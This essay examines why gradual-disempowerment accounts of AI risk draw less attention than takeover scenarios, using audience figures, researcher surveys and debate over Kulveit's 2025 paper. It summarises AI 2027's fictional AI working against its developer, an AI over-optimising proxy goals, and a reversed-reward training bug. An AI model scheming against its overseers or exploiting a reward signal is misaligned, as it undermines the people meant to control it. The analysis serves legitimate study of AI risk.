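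At least one person did find the paper urgent. A reader had received a link to it from a distant acquaintance, a fairly senior employee of a large technology company, whose message amounted to "we are totally screwed". Commenters more often mentioned the paper's lack of practical direction. One found other threats more "shovel-ready". Another admitted to having supported many ideas online without ever acting on them, and suggested that authors explain why a reader should drop other work for theirs.

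### Two attempts at a fuller story

Some writers have tried to supply the missing detail. Rudolf Laine's "A History of the Future, 2025–2040", published online in February 2025, describes fifteen years of AI development as a history book would. It follows laboratories, governments and workers as machines take over more and more of the economy without a robot uprising. This provides the requested trajectory, and the dates show that "gradual" need not mean a century.

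The story's dates also make it easy to prove wrong. If one passes without the predicted event, readers may stop trusting the main argument, as Kopp fears will happen with climate thresholds. A history book about whole industries has few characters to care about, so it is probably better at making readers think than at drawing them in.

By contrast, Laine's earlier short story "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023) follows two space travellers who reach a planet full of working industry and try to find out what happened to its inhabitants. The title is Bostrom's phrase for a society of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit. The mystery gives the story the suspense that slow erosion usually lacks, and readers have two characters to follow. But like Forster and Pixar, Laine starts late and skips most of the small steps that readers would need to believe in.

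No one seems to have tested either work's effect on readers in an experiment, so that effect is a matter of opinion. Giving one group Laine's history and another group *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI may end up killing everyone, would be a poor test because the two differ in length, style and fame as well as in how people lose control.

### An experiment that would compare them

A fair test would use pairs of stories written for the purpose. Both stories in a pair would be the same length and have the same main character, say a budget analyst. Both would end in the same year, with people alive and comfortable but no longer able to change how they are governed. In one story, a single AI system seizes control of the government's computers over a weekend, while in the other the government hands over the same powers one at a time. Researchers would need perhaps ten pairs by different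 writers, because a difference within a single pair might only mean that one story was better written. A control group would read something unrelated.

To measure plausibility, the researchers could ask readers in how many of 100 possible futures something like the story would happen, and which step seemed least likely. To measure urgency, they could ask readers to rank the danger against other public problems and say how soon a government should respond. The best way to measure whether readers know what to do is to ask them, before anyone suggests an answer, to write down one useful thing that they or their government could do. The researchers could then offer readers a real choice, such as whether to give part of their payment for taking part to a relevant charity, and contact everyone again a month later.

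The experiment would need roughly 700 readers for each kind of story to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, about the size of the slow story's effect on support for science funding. Half of each group could also receive a short list of possible remedies at the end. If the list closed most of the gap in how much the two groups acted, writers could keep the slow plot and add better instructions, but if it didn't, the slow plot itself would be the problem.

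## How widely gradual and takeover stories have circulated

An experiment like that would measure how strongly a story affects each reader. A story's effect on public opinion also depends on how many people come across it. Since 2025, takeover stories seem to have reached far more people than stories explicitly about slow erosion.

### Two takeover stories that reached the public

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes the near future month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to build the next one, until its safety team finds evidence that one of them, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of ten votes on whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. The vote is a clear turning point, at least for the reader.

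Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. Another 166,000 watched one long interview with two of its writers. The story reached more than one political audience, as members of the team appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and the conservative host Glenn Beck's show. In China, the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper carried an article about it.

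The biggest audience came from a YouTube film of about half an hour, in which 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, retold the scenario. The film had 8.9 million views by late December 2025 and has since passed 10 million. Viewers watched 29% of it on average, or roughly ten minutes, so many must have stopped long before the endings.

Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US vice president JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast about *AI 2040*, a later scenario by the same team. It may not have persuaded him, since the Guardian reported in September 2026 that he had dismissed AI regulation.

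*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is mostly argument, with a fictional takeover at its centre. It reached number 7 on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on the hardcover nonfiction list, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. NPR (2025) covered its argument nationally, and The New Yorker and The Guardian chose it as one of the best books of the year, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books.

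No sales total for the book seems to be public. Preorders stood at about 5,000 at one point before release. A place on a bestseller list doesn't show how many copies sold, because it depends on what else sold that week. The book almost certainly had far fewer readers than the film had viewers, though someone who finishes the book spends hours with the argument, compared with ten minutes for the film.

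### What is known about the reach of gradual stories

There are no comparable figures for the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues put a summary online, with a page each for the economy, culture and the state, but don't appear to have published visitor numbers. The audience may still have been large, but writers who attract a million visitors usually mention it, and no film of the paper seems to have drawn millions of viewers.

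Others have tried to make the paper easier to read. *Gradual Disempowerment Summary*, by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, puts the reader in 2040 with plenty of money, perfect entertainment and charming AI companions. But other people are too busy with their chatbots to talk, and nothing the reader does affects the world. Unlike the paper, the summary has a setting and a main character.

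The subject reached national television in October 2026. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published on October 19, said that gradual disempowerment might be the hardest such scenario to stop, and that researchers thought the time to prepare was now. One researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". The page first carried a video about extinction. By the next evening, CBS News had replaced it with one about an "often neglected" scenario.

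The headline is some evidence that few people knew the idea, since an editor evidently expected readers not to recognise it. But headline writers like to promise something new. About three weeks earlier the same broadcaster, CBS News, had run *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, a headline written as if readers had already heard the question.

Two opinion pieces that October argued that slow surrender to AI was more likely than takeover. In *AI may not take over the world*, published by the Israeli news site Ynet, Hochman (2026) imagines an AI system called Solomon that has no wish to rule anyone. Tel Aviv's city hall asks it to cut congestion by 20%, and it does. It recommends automatic speed limits when asked to halve road deaths, and a ban on driving when asked to reduce them to zero. To stop terrorism, it wants everyone's messages, locations and purchases. It admits that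 it could manage without this data but says the plan would be 40% less effective, and people click "Accept", as they do each time.

This resembles the story of the invented city, but has a faster plot and better jokes. It relies more on proxy optimisation than on lost skill, and Hochman doesn't explain why voters would accept a ban on driving.

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's AI agents are too unreliable to take over, and that people will have to rebuild their work around the agents to make them reliable. Waymo similarly began its driverless service on well-marked suburban streets in sunny weather. Skorburg worries more about this rebuilding than about AI rebelling. The essay was published in a personal newsletter, where it showed nine likes and one comment.

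### Is the gap closing?

Slow erosion got unusual attention for a little-known idea in autumn 2026, but takeover stories were also popular. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the debate had reached the general public by 9 September. It said people outside the laboratories increasingly heard a researcher's 10% estimate of catastrophe as a safety alarm, much as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave that estimate for an aircraft.

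News coverage of both slow erosion and takeover has grown, which makes it hard to tell whether slow erosion is catching up. If newspapers ran 2 articles on slow erosion and 40 on takeover in the spring, then 10 and 200 in the autumn, coverage of slow erosion would have grown fivefold, but its share would be unchanged and the gap would have widened from 38 articles to 190. Nobody seems to have counted the real articles. The safest conclusion is that slow erosion has become a subject for mainstream news, which it hardly was a year earlier, but still gets less coverage than takeover.

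### Does news favour events?

In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge published *The Structure of Foreign News*, which gave an early and influential list of the qualities that make something newsworthy. They called one of these qualities frequency. A murder happens between two issues of a daily paper, so the next issue can report it, while a dam takes years to build and gets little notice until it opens. They also expected news to favour prominent people, negative events, and stories that can be told through the actions of individuals.

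*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the September 2026 coverage of AI risk to a short run of three events, each with a date and a named person. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Days later, Amodei published an essay calling for companies and countries to pace AI development together.

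Even Hochman opens with Coxon's resignation before arguing that the danger is elsewhere. CBS had no event to report in October, and began with the digital assistants that technology companies keep releasing. The November handover dispute attracted reporters more easily because well-known executives were contradicting one another.

Later research weakens the rule without overturning it. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested Galtung and Ruge's list on British newspapers in *What Is News?* (2001) and found many stories about trends, opinions and speculation with no obvious event behind them. In *What drives media attention for climate change?* (2014), Mike Schäfer, Ana Ivanova and Andreas Schmidt studied newspapers in Australia, Germany and India from 1996 to 2010 and found that international summits and campaigning by environmental groups raised coverage more than the weather did. A slow problem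 can therefore get regular coverage if somebody schedules regular events about it, and publishing an annual count of decisions delegated to AI might do the same for slow erosion.

But a preference for events can't explain the whole gap. *AI 2027* became a bigger story than the 2025 paper, even though they were published only about two months apart and neither reported anything that had happened.

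### Dates, villains and money

A forecast with specific dates gives people claims to argue about, and the arguments spread it further. After *AI 2027* appeared, critics disputed whether tariffs would slow the building of data centres and whether a single bottleneck could ruin its projected speed-up in research. One critic wrote a rival timeline with a stock market crash and a conflict over Taiwan. AI Futures Project replied to the critics and invited bets.

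Kulveit, a lead author of the best-known gradual account, a 2025 paper, publicly accepted a bet against the best-known takeover scenario, *AI 2027*. He bet that it would prove less accurate than an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo. He pays $800 if he is wrong as of April 2028 and collects $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks his chance of losing is below one in nine. The 2025 paper gives no dates, so a similar bet about it would be hard to write.

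However, dates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a story to circulate widely. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive, but their book was a bestseller. Laine's history of 2025–2040 gives dates and describes gradual change, but it seems to have received far less public attention.

Another possible explanation for the takeover story's wider circulation is that it has a villain. Readers can hope that the committee will stop Agent-4, and viewers of the film are asked to pause and think how they would vote. The 2025 paper has no one to oppose in this way. However, the same film-makers' second film, about the week in July 2025 when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", drew a smaller audience even though it had a villain and covered a real event.

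| | Film of *AI 2027* | Film about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Views from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The two films cost about the same, so spending doesn't explain why the first had more than three times as many views. The subject may explain it, since the BBC and another YouTuber also had unusually large audiences for videos about *AI 2027*. But the first film had also been out for three months longer, benefited from being a new channel's debut, and was shared more among friends.

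Takeover writers have put a lot of work into promotion. AI Futures Project built its site with a software group, Lightcone Infrastructure, and included a dashboard of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls. The 2025 paper's site is plain text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, announced their book four months before its release. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, asked supporters to order early in *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI offered reading groups help and possibly free copies in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day!* (2025).

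Promotion can't be the whole explanation either. 80,000 Hours announced its first film in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, but the share of people who clicked on it rose later, when YouTube was mostly showing it to strangers. Sympathetic nonprofits don't fund only takeover stories, since one also funds the CBS reporter who wrote about gradual disempowerment.

The figures rule out a few simple explanations, such as that a story needs a date or that a large budget guarantees an audience. They don't show how much each advantage contributed, because *AI 2027* had nearly all of them. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had also made some successful forecasts in 2021 and risked millions of dollars in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Reporters might have been interested in him whatever he wrote.

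A better test would be for the same channel to film a gradual story with the same presenter, budget and newsletter. An easier test would compare the audiences for the 80,000 Hours podcast's 2025 interviews with Kokotajlo and Duvenaud, which would be much fairer than comparing a film with a paper.

### Gradual stories under other names

Slow erosion may look obscure only because people seldom use the term. Many more people have read about automation, lost skills, AI companions and the power of technology companies than have heard of gradual disempowerment. Gil Duran (2026) reports in *The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Instant Bestseller* that his book about anti-democratic technology billionaires entered the hardcover nonfiction list at number 3 in August 2026. That is five places higher than the rank reported for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, although the two books had different competition.

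Duran's book is about people who want power and are taking it. A reader who accepts all of it might conclude that the remedy is to break up a few companies or tax their owners. Kulveit and colleagues, however, think people could lose influence even if nobody wanted that. The book's success is at least as much evidence that villains make a story popular as it is that slow-erosion stories are popular.

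Stories about jobs come closer to slow erosion. *Yes, AI Will Take Your Job. But What Happens NEXT Is Worse*, a video by the YouTube channel Species, opens with headlines about layoffs and a promise to show viewers step by step how AI could take their jobs. The film of *AI 2027* also includes mass layoffs and protests, and OpenBrain's staff come to defer to Agent-4 as an out-of-touch board defers to a chief executive. Millions of people have therefore heard parts of a slow-erosion story inside a takeover story. But the film's narrator calls the unrest over jobs a sideshow because the main action is in the laboratory.

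Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against such an effect on readers, because headlines about catastrophe didn't make people less concerned about present harms. Editors could still be distracted in this way, since they have limited space for stories.

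The contrary claim is therefore about half right. Worries about the early stages of slow erosion circulate very widely, probably more widely than any takeover scenario. The argument that connects these worries has circulated much less. In that argument, separate losses at work, in culture and in government reinforce one another until people can't reverse them.

Fiction is an exception. *WALL-E* shows nearly the whole decline, and it earned roughly half a billion dollars at the box office, about as much as *Terminator 2* did in 1991, when tickets were cheaper. But *WALL-E* also has a hostile autopilot and a successful revolt, so we can't tell from its earnings how many people would have paid to see the decline alone.

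## Attention to gradual failure inside the AI safety community

Christiano wrote his 2019 account of slow erosion largely for AI safety researchers, so they have had years to think about it. If they still give it little time, they may have neglected it, or they may have considered it and decided that other dangers matter more. Researchers who have considered it should be able to say how likely they think it is. If they have neglected it, they probably spend much less time on it than their own estimates would justify.

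### What researchers believed in 2020

The most useful evidence is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which appeared in June 2021 and reports answers from August 2020. Its authors wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Each was to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

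- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in Part II of Christiano's post.
- AI systems pursue easily measured goals, as in Part I, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between people far worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.
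- Something else happens.

The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. Respondents therefore gave Christiano's slow story about the same probability as the classic story of a single superintelligence. They were asked to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Respondents were not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die). They also disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more.

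Medians can mislead when people disagree this much. The median total for the hostile superintelligence and Christiano's two parts was 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. For example, suppose three researchers each put 50% on a different one of the three scenarios and nothing on the other two. The median for each scenario would be 0, even though every researcher's total is 50%.

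Each named scenario averaged between 15% and 18%, so the two scenarios with power-seeking AI together averaged about twice as much as the slow one. Part of this difference comes from the wording, because the slow scenario excluded any case in which one of the other two also occurred. If decades of erosion ended with influence-seeking systems taking over, for example, the case counted only as Part II.

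The researchers warned readers to take their survey results "with a grain of salt". One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count disasters that better AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war in 2050.

One sign of neglect in the survey is its observation that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, even though researchers rated them all about equally likely. Some of that gap arose because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, while Christiano's post was less than 18 months old when the survey went out. Opinion was also already shifting, with 69% of respondents having lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field.

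*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarised interviews with people in the field, among whom takeover was still the most common catastrophe story. Some interviewees rejected the assumptions behind that story, and some worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or gradual disempowerment.

### Why later surveys can't update the figures

Three surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked about serious harm from AI, but none gave slow erosion a category of its own.

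| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Where slow erosion fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk | Harm within five years from each of 24 risks | Divided among several risks |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Combined with takeover |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public | An AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | Left out unless people die that fast |

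The 2025 study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "loss of human agency and autonomy" includes delegating key decisions to AI, but lost jobs, the declining value of human effort, concentrated power and governance failures are separate risks. An expert worried about the whole process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have had to choose among at least five categories, because each expert could name only three top concerns. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and concentrated power (23.5%).

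The study's severity scale is also harder to apply to gradual harms. Experts could compare a cyberattack with a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, but it is hard to say when a government has lost a catastrophic amount of independence. The researchers acknowledge that people may find the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, which is closely related to slow erosion, ranked 8th among the experts' top concerns but 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that the experts may have been worried about something the scale did not capture.

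The problem is more serious in the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. That figure doesn't measure the chance of a future in which everyone lives comfortably and nobody can change the government's course. A separate question comes closer, and there the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. But a country run like the invented city would still hold elections, so it might never count as authoritarian.

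In the February 2026 survey, taken before a small summit for leaders in the field, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25% and the average was 34%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Others counted in their estimates only futures that kept few or none of humanity's values. The combined figure therefore doesn't show respondents' disagreements about how people would lose control and whether losing it would be a catastrophe.

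The same leaders rated whether various problems should get more or less of the community's resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, and +0.51 for work on making the long-term future better. Takeover by misaligned AI, the standard catastrophe story, averaged −0.14, although leaders who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards giving it more.

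These answers measure what people wanted to change, so someone could think a misaligned takeover is the greatest danger and still say that enough people are working on it. A critic, apparently Kulveit, complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, which he guessed covers about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He added that the reading list had promoted the idea of human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays became prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

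Outside the safety community, existential risk of any kind is a minority concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of AI researchers in which out-of-control AI threatening human existence was the top concern of only 3%. Some of the immediate social harms that worried the rest may be early steps of slow erosion, but a researcher can worry about lost jobs without expecting people to lose control of their governments.

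### Papers, careers and funding

An academic literature on slow erosion has developed since 2025. Jedlička calls gradual scenarios a new class of accounts of existential risk, and cites work by Krook and by Ishizaki and Sugiyama as well as the better-known papers by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. The experts' study from 2025 also draws on the argument that power is widely shared today because institutions need people's work and consent. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted Kulveit and colleagues' position paper, which shows that reviewers thought its case was worth debating, though they didn't necessarily agree with it. Kulveit, Duvenaud and others held a workshop in Vancouver at the time of the conference on whether any good and stable society is possible once AI does most of the work.

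The field's official definitions now also include slow erosion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a broad research agenda, counts passively ceding control to AI as a loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining it. But the methods it describes for assessing the risk, such as finding out how often and why AI systems act against their developers' wishes, mostly suit active undermining. A system that did exactly what a city council asked would pass every test of this kind, even if the council came to depend on it heavily.

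80,000 Hours has a profile of gradual disempowerment, which it labels "exploratory", among the problems it suggests people work on. It says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and doesn't know which interventions would be best. It gives reasons to rank the problem lower: capable AI may help solve it, it may not lead to an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solution, or a future without human control may be acceptable. But it still recommends that more people study the subject, especially those trained in history, economics or political science.

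Nobody seems to have published a total for grants on slow erosion, so it is hard to compare its funding with how widely people in the field believe in the risk. A shortage of people may be a bigger obstacle than money. The broad consensus in essays written for the 2026 summit was that AI safety lacked talented people more than funds. The shortage may be worse for slow erosion, because the work needs people who understand both AI and how governments or economies behave. In early 2025 Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously.

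### Why forum scores are a poor guide

Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, where readers vote posts up or down, but comparing scores is an unreliable way to judge whether gradual stories get more attention than takeover stories. The survey from 2020 appeared with the same text on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has an overlapping readership. The LessWrong copy listed the Effective Altruism Forum version at 154 points in April 2025, while the LessWrong version had 70 in August 2026.

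Posts don't always score higher on the Effective Altruism Forum than on LessWrong. An overview of AI alignment from December 2021 had 127 points on LessWrong in April 2025, but only 45 on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the choice of forum can more than double a post's score in either direction, a similar gap between two posts on different subjects is weak evidence of what readers think about those subjects.

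Even on LessWrong alone, a fair comparison would need posts of about the same age by equally well-known authors. Famous authors start with more readers, the number of voters changes over the years, and popular old posts keep gaining votes as later posts link to them. Votes from established members also count for more. Christiano's two stories would be the most obvious pair to compare because they have the same author and date, but he published them in a single post, *What failure looks like*, so they share one score.

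A vote doesn't record why someone liked a post. Readers may upvote a clear argument they think is wrong, and a high score doesn't mean anyone will work on the problem.

### Kulveit's diagnosis

In early February 2025, less than a week after the paper came out, Kulveit described how people had responded to its argument in conversations over the previous year and a half. He focused on thoughtful people who engaged with other arguments about existential risk but seemed to avoid this one. He called his account subjective and said his co-authors had not agreed to it, though some had noticed similar patterns.

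Kulveit called one pattern of response a shell game. When he said that automation would weaken people's economic power, someone would answer that the state could redistribute the wealth. When he explained why the state might stop listening to people, they would say that democratic culture would prevent it. When he turned to culture, they would suggest an economic or political remedy. Each answer was reasonable by itself, but the economy, the state and culture would all be losing their need for people at the same time. Kulveit met this response most often among specialists in one of the three.

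Specialists can each be right about the system they study and still badly underestimate the overall danger if they treat the systems' failures as independent. Suppose an economist, a political scientist and a scholar of culture each think there is a 20% chance that the system they study will stop serving people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three systems fail is 0.8%. If the same cause makes all of them fail or none, the chance is 20%.

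Kulveit called another pattern the flinch. Someone would follow the argument about jobs, then turn to a detail such as whether machines would really outcompete people at giving massages. Others treated the argument as familiar, saying, for instance, that he was retelling Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems.

Alignment researchers often said that future AI would deal with gradual disempowerment if it was aligned, and that everyone was doomed if it wasn't. Kulveit asked whom such an AI would be aligned to. The most capable systems would probably come from a large company or a government, and weaker AI would already have changed that institution's goals and how much it needed people. Ordinary people could not count on having their own superintelligence. He agreed that a sudden loss of control might come first, but thought that gradual disempowerment would make coups more likely.

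His last explanation was local incentives. The leading AI companies grew out of worries about the technical dangers of AI, and their plans depend on influencing the technology, so a problem that remains after the technology works as intended is awkward for them. He pointed to Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, which makes detailed predictions about curing diseases but says little about what happens when the current economy no longer makes sense, except that society will need to discuss it. Careers and grants in AI safety had also formed around other problems.

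Kulveit's diagnosis is most convincing about the shell game, because anyone can check that mistake in reasoning without guessing at motives. The flinch is harder to identify. One of the argument's main premises is that machines will outcompete people at nearly everything, so someone who asks about massages may be testing that premise rather than avoiding the argument. Incentives also don't always have the expected effect. Anthropic employees worked with two of the paper's authors on the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, although that study was about individual users, not whether institutions would still need people.

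Kulveit himself ended by saying that he didn't know what was really going on.

### Simpler explanations

The bluntest reply came from the reader who had stopped after the executive summary. They said Kulveit was psychoanalysing people who simply thought he was wrong. They also expected faster progress and more concentrated power. They accepted that the paper might answer these doubts, but had no particular reason to trust that it would. Other people would stop for different reasons, all of which would look like avoidance to a frustrated author.

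Kulveit answered that most people ignore most arguments, and that he was describing those who had engaged with this one. The distinction is fair, but it means his diagnosis can explain only some odd conversations. The blunt reply he was answering may explain why far more people never discussed the argument.

Another reader thought the main obstacle was the time needed to evaluate such work. Kulveit said the paper's introduction took at most ten minutes to read and could hardly be clearer. The reader replied that they might see links to 100 fairly interesting articles in a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. The reader knew the authors and much of the related work, had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper, and still hadn't found it easy. They predicted that making the arguments 50% better would attract few new readers, but that a recommendation from someone prestigious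 would attract many.

If that is right, attention is a bad measure of what researchers would conclude after weighing the evidence. Takeover stories also get more attention because people who entered the field through Bostrom or Yudkowsky already know the argument and can read a new version quickly.

A third explanation is that it is clearer how to work on other threats. One alignment researcher, who hadn't read the paper but had heard similar arguments a few months earlier, thought they were important and didn't know how to refute them. The researcher also had plenty of ideas for technical alignment and almost none for this problem, and noticed an impulse to dismiss the problem for that reason. They decided to continue with alignment, which they thought was going well, but suggested that others consider switching.

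This researcher hadn't rejected slow erosion or called it unlikely, and had been unusually honest about the temptation to ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that nobody had a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. One commenter doubted that research could produce one, because they couldn't think of any large social change that had gone as its planners intended. Another replied that limited power to steer society is still some power.

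But hard problems can be worth working on if few people have tried. Suppose two dangers are equally serious, and each doubling of the number of researchers on a problem brings the same amount of progress. The value of one more researcher is then roughly proportional to

*s*/*n*,

where *s* is how much progress a doubling brings and *n* is the number already working on the problem. If takeover has 1,000 researchers and slow erosion has 10, the next person does more good on slow erosion even if *s* is ten times smaller, because 0.1/10 is ten times 1/1,000. These numbers are invented, and the formula fails if nobody knows how to make any progress at all. It also ignores the fact that an experienced alignment researcher may be a poor political scientist. Still, "other work is clearer" is a better reason for a particular person to stay where they are than for a whole field to do so.

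### Is it the subject or the kind of story?

The AI safety community may be more reluctant to think about failures without a clever opponent than about slow erosion in particular. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026), Kendiukhov argues that the community puts too little effort into scenarios in which people handle artificial superintelligence (ASI) with extreme incompetence.

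One of Kendiukhov's examples is a bug at OpenAI that reversed the reward signal of a language model during training. The people rating its output had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed the bug only after training had finished. A story in which humanity loses control like this would be embarrassing to read and would contain no battle of wits.

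Such a failure could happen overnight, so it isn't slow erosion. The councillors in the invented city are also fairly competent, and each of their decisions makes sense at the time. In both kinds of story, nobody outwits anyone. If researchers neglect both, the usual explanations for the neglect of slow erosion, such as its vague dates or its dependence on economics, are incomplete.

Kendiukhov's post found an audience. It was recorded for LessWrong's podcast, which takes only posts that the site's editors have selected or that have at least 125 points. Another post from the same month, "Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy", makes a claim very close to the one Kulveit and colleagues make about competition, but a count of posts with "gradual disempowerment" in the title would not include it.

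The leaders' priorities in February 2026 provide some evidence that the kind of story affects how much attention a risk gets. By a wide margin, they wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. That danger, like gradual disempowerment, can arise even if AI does what its owners want, so these leaders evidently accept that aligning AI with its owners is not enough. But unlike gradual disempowerment, a seizure of power has a villain and a decisive event. One respondent favoured work on it partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. Others may just think a seizure of power is more likely, as Davidson does, or that more can be done about it.

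Yet Laine's history of 2025–2040, which changed the form and supplied the kind of detailed trajectory that some readers of the 2025 paper wanted, doesn't seem to have drawn many researchers into the subject. The alignment researcher who stayed in alignment had found the argument persuasive without a story, but lacked a concrete project to work on. A list of projects that one person could finish in a year, such as recording how often a city council changes its AI's draft budget, would probably help such people more than another scenario.
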